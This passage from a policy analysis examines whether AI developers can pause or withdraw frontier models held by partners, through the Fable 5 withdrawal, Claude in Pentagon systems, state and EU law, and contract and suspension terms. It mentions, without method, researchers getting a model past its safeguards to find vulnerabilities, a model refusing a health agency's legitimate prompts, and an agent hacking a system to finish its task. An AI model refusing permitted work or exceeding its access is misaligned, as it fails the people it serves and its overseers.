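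OpenAI would also have struggled to keep a finished model secret from Microsoft. In May 2026, Elon Musk's lawyer questioned Nadella in court about the 2023 version of the companies' agreement. Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that it gave Microsoft the right to place 20 engineers inside OpenAI during the first three years, and that Nadella acknowledged this would have made one in ten of OpenAI's engineers a Microsoft employee. The lawyer also said that the 2023 terms extended Microsoft's access to AGI, long before OpenAI announced such rights in October 2025. Engineers inside OpenAI could have told Microsoft what to ask for, even if they couldn't have taken a model's weights back with them.

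### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic's partners seem to have respected its limit on Claude Mythos. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 and its more heavily protected counterpart, Fable 5, on 9 June 2026, AWS offered Mythos 5 only to customers who already had access to Mythos Preview. On Bedrock, AWS's list of approved customers and its willingness to stick to that list were therefore mainly what kept the general public from using Mythos 5.

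AWS could presumably have sold the less protected version more widely, and there is no sign that it did. This is mildly reassuring, since a developer can evidently keep some say over who uses a dangerous model after giving it to a partner. But Amazon and Anthropic weren't in dispute, and Amazon had little reason to break the limit because it could sell Fable 5 to everyone else. AWS's announcement also shows only which customers it meant to supply, so outsiders might not have found out if it had let in a few more than Anthropic wanted.

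### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Amazon and Anthropic disagreed within days of the launch, but this time the partner raised the alarm. Amazon's researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Amazon took its findings to the US government on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It isn't clear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cited a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon wouldn't discuss the matter.

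Anthropic wanted to keep Fable 5 on sale, and officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw it. At 1 p.m. Washington time, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but wouldn't explain the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, later said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused.

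The government then used export controls to restrict foreigners' access. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company cut off all users because it couldn't reliably check their nationality in real time.

AWS posted a notice that Anthropic had "asked us to revoke access" to the two models for all users in all regions, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) dates the notice to 01:26 UTC on 13 June. That was 9:26 p.m. in Washington, four hours and five minutes after the directive arrived. Axios reported that users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

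The wording of AWS's notice is evidence that Anthropic had to ask AWS to act, as one would expect from the way Bedrock works. The notice also suggests that Amazon kept selling Fable 5 for about a day after reporting the model to the government. Amazon could presumably have taken it off Bedrock itself, but perhaps its contract discouraged that or it didn't think the danger was serious enough.

The other clouds lost the model too. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reported that Microsoft Foundry and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, lost it at the same time as Bedrock, but gave no source. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is better evidence. In it, the company promised to restore access on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry, so all three must have lost the model, although Anthropic didn't say when each of them switched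 it off.

#### Why four hours may be unusually fast

Apart from the government's order, AWS had reasons to act quickly that it might not have in another case. Amazon had warned officials about the model. Customers had been using Fable 5 for only three days, so few could have come to depend on it, and the other Claude models were still available. The episode shows that a big cloud company can remove a model from every region in an evening, but it might take much longer if thousands of customers objected.

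Bringing the model back took longer. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to restore Fable 5 on its own services the next day. For partner clouds, it promised only to restore access "as quickly as possible". In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back sooner, after the government approved this on 26 June.

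#### Whether Amazon or Anthropic was right about the danger

Anthropic's technical case looks fairly strong. It tried the exploit demonstration on eight other models, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could reproduce it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions a system's defenders would ask. She thought the government had overreacted. But neither the tests nor her assessment is fully independent, because Anthropic ran the tests and gave her the report. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and said the episode could have been avoided if the company had moved to fix the model or pause access.

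Whoever was right, the case shows that a partner can sometimes want a pause more than the developer does, which is the reverse of the usual worry about partners. Amazon had a financial stake in Fable 5's success but still took its concerns to the government, though it also competes with Anthropic and may have had mixed motives.

### Claude in US military systems

The best evidence on whether a developer can disable a model after delivering it comes from Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. The Pentagon is a customer rather than a business partner, but like a partner with custody of a model, it and its contractors were running Claude on systems that Anthropic couldn't reach.

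US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using the model for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon began insisting on a right to "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

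On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of military work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth chose to designate it a supply chain risk.

#### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

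The Pentagon justified the designation partly by arguing that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it could do neither. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that once Claude is supporting military operations on a partner's platform, the company has no continuing access to the model and can influence it only before deployment.

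Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case in August, found that nobody had rebutted the claim that Anthropic can't "access, alter, or shut down" a model already running on the Pentagon's systems, or see what the military asks Claude. Claude Gov has a safeguard that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the safeguard can't block anything.

To update a model, Anthropic has to train a new one that replaces it completely, whereas a maker of ordinary software might send out a small update. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the new model before anyone uses it for operations. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous flaw in the old model, it could offer a replacement, but the Pentagon would decide whether and when to install it.

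Anthropic had an obvious interest in giving this account, because it was trying to prove that it couldn't sabotage the military. Much of the technical detail came from a declaration by its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. But the Pentagon and its contractors operate the systems, so they were well placed to find a back door. They had every reason to show one to the judge, but didn't. On 17 March the Pentagon's lead negotiator, Emil Michael, declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off. A week later he filed a second declaration without that claim, and the government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". The evidence for Anthropic's account is close to conclusive for those military systems.

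It is less conclusive for ordinary commercial clouds. The safeguards in commercial versions of Claude can sometimes intervene while a customer is using the model, whereas those in Claude Gov can't. But the most important similarity is that Anthropic can't log in to either Bedrock or the Pentagon's systems.

#### Limits that only a contract enforces

Lin described Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon as a purely contractual limit. Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically or directly see how the military used the model. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. This would have worked only if the Pentagon chose to call.

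An Anthropic executive once questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. News reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The government treated the question as a sign that Anthropic might interfere in future. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop anything, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to that use.

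Anthropic never tried to switch Claude off, and it would have had no technical means of doing so. If it had wanted the Pentagon to stop using Claude, it would have had to persuade the Pentagon or a contractor, or go to court.

#### How long removal took

The Pentagon kept using Claude after the two sides fell out. When Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February, he also told Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove the company's products, which would have taken them to the start of September. On 9 March, Anthropic noted in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that the military was reportedly still using Claude in its most important missions.

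*Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) reports that a government lawyer told Lin at a hearing on 30 July that the Pentagon expected to finish the removal by 30 September. That date was seven months after Hegseth's announcement and apparently about four weeks later than planned.

The Pentagon wasn't defying Anthropic by continuing to use Claude, because Anthropic hadn't asked it to stop and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier. But the delay in removing Claude is a warning for anyone planning a withdrawal. The Pentagon had publicly called the model a national security risk, yet gave itself months to remove it because it had built Claude into its work. By contrast, AWS took an evening to remove a model that customers had been using for three days.

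#### What a developer still controls

After the claim about a kill switch collapsed, the government focused on future models. Its lawyer told Lin that the Pentagon needed access to the latest models and that Anthropic could slip a new restriction into each one.

The federal appeals court in Washington was more receptive to this argument. On 25 September it upheld a separate designation of Anthropic, under a broader law than the one in Lin's case, as Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* confirms. Anthropic had told the court that it had no remote kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted by Bot Mutiny.

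The court was deciding whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier, not whether a developer could enforce a pause. But its reasoning shows how much anyone running a model depends on the developer for the next one. That dependence gives the developer leverage, which wouldn't help much in an emergency because the partner would already have the dangerous model.

A developer can also train limits into a model before delivery. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to resolve the problem. The incident shows that built-in limits can restrict even customers with a legitimate purpose, though nobody suggested that Anthropic had meant to obstruct the agency. A partner with the weights could still remove the refusals by fine-tuning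 the model.

### How much so few cases can show

None of these episodes involved a safety pause that a developer chose for itself and a partner opposed. OpenAI reportedly advised Microsoft to slow down but doesn't seem to have forbidden the launch. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 because the government left it little choice, and Anthropic never asked the Pentagon to stop using Claude altogether. No developer in these episodes refused to deliver a finished model to a partner that had a right to it. Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic is the closest case, but he was demanding different terms for Claude, not a model that Anthropic had withheld.

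Partners may have defied pauses in cases that never became public. The cases in this section became public for particular reasons: Bing's chatbot behaved strangely in front of reporters, a government order removed Fable 5 from sale worldwide, and Anthropic took the Pentagon to court. A disagreement that two companies settled privately would probably have left no public trace.

That could make partners look worse or better than they are. If OpenAI had asked Microsoft to delay ten products and Microsoft had agreed nine times, the public might have heard only about the tenth. But a partner that kept using a withdrawn model for its own research would have good reason to hide it, and the developer might not be able to detect it. Nobody can work out from a handful of public disputes how often partners cooperate.

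The Bing case is also dated, because Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their agreement more than once since the Indian test and Microsoft now has strong models of its own. Microsoft has less need to rush out an unfinished OpenAI model than it had in 2022, but it would also lose less if OpenAI stopped sending new ones.

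## Laws, safety policies and interests that could restrain a partner

Suppose Microsoft has a copy of Dunnock and a valid licence to sell access to it, but OpenAI has withheld the model because it could help a novice make a pathogen. California's and New York's AI laws would give regulators almost no way to stop Microsoft. The European Union's AI Act probably would let regulators stop it, because Microsoft would probably count as the model's provider there. Elsewhere, Microsoft would be restrained mainly by its own interests, which give it much more reason to respect a short pause than a long one.

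### Who answers for the model in California

California's SB 53 puts its duties on "frontier developers". The law's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. OpenAI trained Dunnock, so it is the model's developer. A company that has only sold access to other companies' models would have no duties under the law.

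Microsoft trains its own models, though, and MAI-Base-2 is close to the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Microsoft trained it on about 16,000 chips for 38 days, so each chip would have needed to average about 1.9 quadrillion operations a second to reach the threshold. Chips of that type can manage roughly 2.5 quadrillion at 16-bit precision and 5 quadrillion at 8-bit, but large training runs usually achieve less than half the maximum. MAI-Base-2 therefore probably fell short if Microsoft trained it at 16-bit precision, but may just have passed the threshold at 8-bit. Later training counts towards the total, and the law also covers companies that intend to use that much computing power, so Microsoft is probably a frontier developer already, or soon will be.

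If so, one clause of SB 53 might apply to Dunnock. It requires a frontier developer to publish a report on a model's intended uses and restrictions before or when it deploys "a new frontier model". Developers with revenue above $500 million also have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The clause isn't limited to models the company trained itself. But the assessments come from the company's safety framework, which covers "the large frontier developer's frontier models", and Microsoft could argue that Dunnock is OpenAI's. A court would probably accept that, since a literal reading would make cloud companies report on models the developers had already covered. Even if the clause applied, Microsoft could publish a report and start selling Dunnock the same day, because SB 53 gives the state no power to block a release.

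Fine-tuning Dunnock probably wouldn't make Microsoft its developer. A frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" the required amount of computing power, and a typical fine-tuning run uses a tiny fraction of that. The law does add later fine-tuning to the original training when it measures a model, which could suggest that whoever fine-tunes a model is treated as having used the total. But that reading would make every bank that adjusted a large model a frontier developer, and the legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. Selling Dunnock under Microsoft's own name would make no difference, because the definition depends on who did the training.

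#### When delivery counts as deployment

SB 53 might do more to stop OpenAI from handing over a withheld model than to stop Microsoft from using one. The law defines "deploy" as "to make a frontier model available to a third party" to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI but doesn't appear to control it, so it is presumably a third party. If OpenAI sent Microsoft Dunnock's weights for use in Copilot, OpenAI would arguably have deployed the model, even if no customer ever used it.

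OpenAI also has to comply with its own published safety framework. If the framework ruled out deploying Dunnock, sending it to Microsoft could break California law, and OpenAI would have a good reason to refuse even if its contract required delivery.

However, the definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model. OpenAI could say that it sent Microsoft an early copy for testing and fitting to Microsoft's chips. Such early sharing is also the most likely way for Microsoft to end up with a model that OpenAI later withholds.

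### New York's registration rule

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act's definitions of a frontier developer and of deployment, set out in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* (Public.Law), match California's. *From Transparency to Oversight*, a JD Supra article on the Act before its final amendment, noted that the Act didn't regulate companies that deploy models as a separate group.

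The amended law has a registration rule that might go further. The bill text, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), forbids a large frontier developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The penalty clause applies to "any person" who does so without the required filing. "Operate" aptly describes what a cloud company does with someone else's model. But the rule requires only large frontier developers to file, so "any person" may not extend the penalty to anyone else.

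Registration wouldn't be much of an obstacle. The required statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, so Microsoft could go a year without filing for $365,000. Fines for other violations, such as failing to report a serious incident, can reach $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state office that runs the scheme can write further reporting rules, which could cover licensees more clearly.

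Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Why Europe might treat Microsoft as the provider

The EU AI Act puts its duties on a model's provider, which Article 3 defines as a company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark". Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU, according to the law firm Freshfields. OpenAI never did this with Dunnock, so Microsoft would be the first to place it on the EU market if it sold access to the model in Europe.

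If Microsoft sold Dunnock in the EU, it could count as the provider even though it neither developed the model nor asked OpenAI to develop it for Microsoft. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company as the provider in a similar case, where the developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the company builds the model into a product and sells it there. A withheld model is arguably one that the developer has excluded from every market, though OpenAI would be wise to put that in writing. Selling Dunnock under its own name would strengthen the case against Microsoft, but Microsoft would probably have the provider's duties even if it kept OpenAI's name.

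The rules on fine-tuning are more lenient. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If Dunnock took 6 × 10²⁶ operations to train, Microsoft could use up to 2 × 10²⁶ without becoming a provider. Freshfields notes that if a company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for the most powerful models is a third of 10²⁵, which is 60 times lower in this example. Because Microsoft has inside knowledge of OpenAI's models, it could have a much higher limit than an outsider.

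A company whose changes to a model cross the threshold has duties only for those changes, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). This would leave a serious gap if Microsoft could rely on it for Dunnock, since most of the danger was there before Microsoft changed the model. But the law firm CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, describes these modifiers as companies that adapt a model already on the market. Dunnock never reached the market, so Microsoft would more likely be responsible for the whole model.

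If OpenAI instead sells Dunnock in Europe for a year and then withdraws it, Microsoft could fine-tune it lightly and keep selling it without becoming the provider, because OpenAI was the first to place it on the market. The EU rules therefore restrain a partner more from releasing a withheld model than from keeping a withdrawn one running.

As provider, Microsoft would have to document Dunnock and assess and reduce its serious risks. To do this, it would need information about the model's training, which OpenAI might refuse to supply. The European Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that neither state law contains. But an EU order wouldn't stop Microsoft from selling Dunnock in the United States.

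| If Microsoft releases Dunnock | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the model? | OpenAI, though Microsoft may owe a report | OpenAI, though Microsoft may have to register | Probably Microsoft |
| Does light fine-tuning by Microsoft change that? | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Does using Microsoft's name change that? | No | No | It strengthens the case that Microsoft is the provider |
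| Can the regulator order Microsoft to stop under this law? | No | No | Yes, within the EU |

### Safety policies on models made by others

Microsoft, Amazon and Google have each published a frontier safety framework, listing dangerous abilities to test for and what the company will do if a model has them. Each company wrote its framework mainly for models it builds. Amazon's, published in 2025, covers frontier models that Amazon develops, which leaves out Claude on Bedrock. Microsoft's framework calls for checks during pre-training, which Microsoft can't do on a model that OpenAI trained. Google's covers its own models, such as Gemini.

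Microsoft also reviews its own products before launch, including those that use another company's model. Its joint board with OpenAI used to review models before deployment, although it is unclear whether the board still meets. But if the only formal commitment to hold back a dangerous model covers Microsoft's own models, an executive can release Dunnock without violating the framework.

A partner could close this gap by promising to apply the same tests and limits to every frontier model it serves. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with their own frameworks, which might make that promise enforceable there. But the duty covers a framework for the company's own models, so a court might treat a promise about another company's models as voluntary.

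The developers' policies have the opposite weakness, because they cover the right models but don't bind the partner. Anthropic's 2025 policy, since replaced, required the company to document how its most dangerous models would meet its standards even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. The rule was sensible, but it bound only Anthropic. The two developers' current policies can give them a reason to set conditions before they hand over a model, as Anthropic did with customers' data on Bedrock, but give them no power over a copy that a partner already has.

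#### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has one body that can stop a release against its managers' wishes, the Safety and Security Committee. The committee is part of the board of the non-profit foundation that controls the company. In 2025, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release.

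This power almost certainly doesn't reach Microsoft directly. OpenAI made the agreements with the two states, and Microsoft is neither a party to them nor a company that OpenAI controls. If the committee halted Dunnock after Microsoft had received a copy, the halt would have the same effect on Microsoft as any other request from OpenAI. The attorneys general could press OpenAI to use whatever contractual rights it has, but their pressure wouldn't create new ones.

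The committee would be more useful before Dunnock is delivered. If handing Dunnock to Microsoft counts as a release, the committee could forbid it, and OpenAI might then have to break either its agreements with two states or its contract with Microsoft. It would probably rather break the contract and pay Microsoft damages. Microsoft would find it hard to claim surprise, because it was renegotiating its own rights while the states were negotiating the committee's powers.

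### What the partner stands to gain or lose

Microsoft would gain revenue by ignoring a pause, but it would risk its relationship with OpenAI. Whether the revenue would justify the risk depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. Suppose Microsoft could earn $10 million a day from Dunnock, and OpenAI's future models are worth $5 billion a year to it. Selling Dunnock through a 30-day pause would bring in $300 million, which would not justify more than a 6% chance of losing OpenAI's new models for a year. Selling it through a year-long pause would bring in $3.65 billion, and the chance of that loss would have to exceed 73% to outweigh the revenue.

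These numbers are invented and probably overstate the temptation, because many customers would buy a different model from Microsoft instead. But they illustrate why a partner that readily accepts a two-week pause might start to argue after six months.

OpenAI couldn't simply cut off Microsoft, whose licence runs through 2032, but it could deliver new models late or stop helping Microsoft's engineers. That threat is weaker now that Microsoft has its own models. Amazon has no published right to future Claude models, so it would have more to lose by antagonising Anthropic.

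A stake in the developer also gives a partner a reason for caution. If Dunnock caused a disaster that took $100 billion off OpenAI's value, Microsoft would lose about $27 billion on its shares. But a long pause could also reduce the value of those shares by letting competitors catch up. Investors don't seem to punish a short delay. Anthropic's stock rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November 2026, after the company announced that it would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. However, one morning's trading is weak evidence, and Anthropic made other announcements that day.

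#### Liability after a warning

Liability is probably the strongest commercial reason to respect a pause. In an American negligence case, victims generally have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. Microsoft would struggle to deny that a pathogen attack was foreseeable if OpenAI had already sent it the test results and explained why it was withholding Dunnock.

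OpenAI would have strong reason to blame Microsoft, and New York's law preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. A developer that wants a partner to stop should therefore send it a clear written warning with the evidence. This takes little effort, and the partner's lawyers will notice it.

The threat of liability is weaker if the harm is hard to trace. If a few of Dunnock's customers used it to commit fraud a little more efficiently, the victims might never learn which model was involved. The threat is also weaker for the worst risks, since the damage from a pandemic could far exceed what even Microsoft could pay.

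Concern for its reputation could also restrain the partner, for similar reasons. Microsoft sells security software to governments and banks, and selling AI that its maker considers too dangerous would badly damage its reputation with them. But that concern wouldn't stop Microsoft from using Dunnock in its own research, where nobody outside the company would see it.

### Nadella's advice to stop and fix the fault

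Satya Nadella has come close to endorsing safety pauses. On the All-In podcast in September 2026, he discussed laboratories that had decided to slow down, according to *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型*, a Chinese translation published by 林 (2026). He compared their problem to a database fault that loses customers' data, which engineers have to stop and repair. In his view, a laboratory that finds a comparably serious fault in a model should hold the release until it has fixed it. He also supported outside testing, provided the testers didn't become too close to the developer.

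Nadella was talking about laboratories, not companies that license their models, but his reasoning implies that Microsoft should stop too, because any fault in the model would also be in Microsoft's copy. Similarly, a company that licensed a database would be reckless to keep selling it after learning from its maker that the database was losing data.

He also said that part of an engineer's job is to decide whether a fault is serious enough to stop work, can wait, or is so rare that it hardly matters. OpenAI and Microsoft could accept all of this and still disagree about Dunnock. Microsoft might think its own filters had dealt with the problem.

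A dangerous ability also differs from an ordinary fault. Nadella's comparison works well for one of his examples, an AI agent that hacks into a system to complete its task. Dunnock, however, may do exactly what its user asks, and it is dangerous because it is good at biology. OpenAI might not be able to fix that without making the model much less useful, so a pause to "fix the bug" could last a very long time.

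In the same interview, Nadella stressed the value of spreading AI widely and advised companies not to depend on any one model. He also criticised arrangements in which customers would lose their data if a supplier revoked their licence. He was talking about customers' control of their own information, but the remark gives little reason to think he would favour letting suppliers cut customers off.

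His comments are some evidence that Microsoft would cooperate if OpenAI found a clear malfunction. They are much weaker evidence that Microsoft would cooperate in a case such as Dunnock, where the model works and the danger comes from people who misuse it.

### What a government order would change

A partner can negotiate over a voluntary pause by asking to see the evidence, offering a filter as a compromise or insisting on the notice period in its contract. A government order leaves much less room to negotiate, because disobeying it can bring fines or prosecution, whatever the licence allows. If the order covers every developer, it also removes the fear that competitors will use the pause to get ahead.

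Mowshowitz (2026), commenting on Anthropic's prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company would accept outside evaluators on its own but wanted any further slowdown to apply to the whole industry. Anthropic has since gone a little further on its own, with a six-week delay.

The effect of an order depends on whom it names and what it forbids. Lutnick addressed the June 2026 directive to Anthropic. US export rules let the Commerce Department impose a restriction by writing to a particular company, and the letter normally binds only that company. AWS removed the Claude models within hours, but if it had refused, the government might have needed to send AWS a separate order, which would presumably have taken very little time.

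The directive also restricted only foreigners' access, so a cloud company with better records than Anthropic's might have argued that it could keep serving customers it knew to be American. An export-control order is therefore poorly suited to stopping a model that is just as dangerous when Americans use it.

Government officials may, however, want to force a developer to supply a model, as Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act showed. If the military wanted Dunnock, an order could override OpenAI's pause, and the copy on Microsoft's computers would be a convenient source.

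### Whether proposed federal laws would reach licensees

Stan (2026), summarising a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, wrote that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September 2026 that would give the US government the more direct power to block the release of certain advanced models, with an appeal to the federal courts. The bill would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators hadn't published a text. If the government could block a model's release no matter who released it, it could stop Microsoft from selling Dunnock. The design requirement might not stop Microsoft, because it applies to developers.

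Dario Amodei has argued for similar powers since at least June, when he called for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, he rejected a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable and proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of frontier development.

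The outline is aimed at companies that build frontier models, and how far a law based on it would bind a licensee depends on the drafting. Amodei described risk assessments as a requirement for "commercially released models". A law with that wording could easily cover Microsoft if the company released Dunnock. But evaluators inside OpenAI wouldn't see what Microsoft did with its copy.

The speed limit is the rule a partner could most easily get around. Amodei proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, as Parekh notes. Suppose OpenAI finished such a model on 1 March 2027 and sent Microsoft a copy that day. With a 90-day limit, OpenAI couldn't use the model to improve its successor until 30 May. If the limit applied only to the company that trained the model, Microsoft could use it to help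 build the next MAI model immediately. Congress could prevent this by applying the wait to everyone with a copy of the model.

Amodei's position on liability would apply to licensees most easily. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. Complying with the new law wouldn't protect them from liability. If Microsoft sold Dunnock after OpenAI's warning, Microsoft would presumably bear most of the fault. Amodei also wanted to let states pass stricter laws in most areas, whereas the Senate draft would override state AI laws.

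Any of this may take a long time. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have shown interest in AI legislation, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

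## Contract terms and technical controls that would bind a partner

Until a law settles the matter, a developer must rely on its contract for power over a partner, and its bargaining position is strongest before it hands over the weights. OpenAI's April 2026 summary of its deal with Microsoft lists neither a right to suspend a model nor a duty to delete one. The October 2025 phrase "appropriate safety guardrails" came closest to either, but it applied only to models made after AGI. A developer can also encrypt the weights and keep the key, so that the partner's machines can't run the model without the developer's permission.

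### Six terms to negotiate in advance

| Term | Form of pause it serves | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer delivers weights only after its own safety approval | Withheld model | The partner already has an early copy for testing. |
| The developer may suspend use | Withdrawal, or a withheld model that the partner already has | The companies disagree about whether the danger is serious enough. |
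| The partner puts matching duties on its customers and sublicensees | Withdrawal | One reseller's contract leaves the duty out. |
| The partner may not train the model further or distil it | Mainly halted training | The developer can't see a breach, or the partner builds on an older model. |
| The partner deletes its copies and proves it | Permanent withdrawal, or a withheld model | The partner overlooks or hides a copy. |
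| Either side can get a quick order from a court or arbitrator | All three | The model runs while the judge reads the evidence. |

The term controlling delivery is the most valuable of these, because a developer that never sends the weights has nothing to get back. But a partner needs time before a launch to fit a new model to its chips. For that work, the developer could send a half-trained version with the same architecture but probably fewer dangerous abilities. Or it could send the finished weights encrypted and hold the key until it has completed its safety tests.

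Duties on resellers matter because a model can pass through several companies. The cloud company Cirrascale sells Google's Gemini models on its own platform, including to customers whose systems have no outside connection. To withdraw Gemini everywhere, Google would need Cirrascale to stop offering it and to have contracts that require its customers to stop using it.

Only a limit on further training would do much to stop a partner from getting around a halted training run. A ban that named only Linnet, the model that OpenAI stopped training before delivery, wouldn't keep Microsoft from training an older model instead. OpenAI would also need the right to freeze further training on its older models, and Microsoft would resist that term much more strongly because those models may be safe as they are.

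Proof of deletion is usually a statement signed by a senior executive, perhaps with an outside auditor checking the storage records. An audit can't rule out that someone kept a copy, but a false statement would expose the partner to a fraud claim, and most executives would be reluctant to sign one.

A US judge can take days, or occasionally only hours, to order a company to stop doing something, but usually wants evidence of harm that money couldn't repair. The contract can state that running a suspended model causes such harm, although the judge doesn't have to agree. Some arbitration bodies can appoint an emergency arbitrator within a day or two. That may suit companies that want to keep the evidence private, but the developer would still need a court if the partner ignored the arbitrator. The contract should therefore require the partner to stop running the model before it disputes the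 suspension.

### A sample suspension clause

A contract could bind a partner to a pause with terms like these, which are illustrative and don't come from a real contract. The developer may suspend a model by sending a written notice that summarises evidence that the model could cause, or help someone cause, mass casualties or the failure of essential services. Within 12 hours, the partner must stop using the model and anything it has made from the model, and must make its customers and resellers stop. The developer must stop its own use, and that of its other partners, by the same deadline. Either company may run the model to test or repair it if a reviewer named in the contract agrees. The reviewer must decide within seven days whether the evidence justifies the suspension, and the model stays off in the meantime. A suspension ends after 30 days unless the reviewer renews it, for up to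 30 days at a time, and the developer may end it sooner. If the reviewer upholds the suspension, the developer must extend the partner's rights by the number of days lost. If not, the suspension ends and the developer must pay for the partner's losses. If the reviewer finds that nobody can make the model safe, the partner must delete every copy within 14 days and prove this to the reviewer.

The clause works fairly well for Pipit, the deployed Claude model that explains how to make nerve agents if a user tries a simple trick. If Anthropic gave AWS notice at 9 a.m. on 1 March, Pipit would be off Bedrock by 9 p.m. that day instead of 184 days later. AWS removed Fable 5 in about four hours, so 12 hours seems achievable. The Reviewer would rule by 8 March, and Anthropic could bring Pipit back as soon as it had a reliable filter.

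The clause is too strict for some of Pipit's customers. A hospital, for example, may use the model only to summarise patients' notes, in software that doesn't let anyone ask about nerve agents. Twelve hours is very little time for the hospital to replace the model. A better clause would let the Reviewer exempt customers who pose little risk and would suffer badly from a shutdown.

A more serious weakness is that the developer can't suspend a model without evidence that it's dangerous. If OpenAI has test results showing that Dunnock, its withheld model, could help a novice make a pathogen, Microsoft has to stop using its copy, even for private research. But if OpenAI is worried about Dunnock and hasn't finished testing it, it has no evidence to put in the notice. The clause needs a short automatic hold for new models, perhaps 14 days, during which the developer doesn't have to justify the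 hold.

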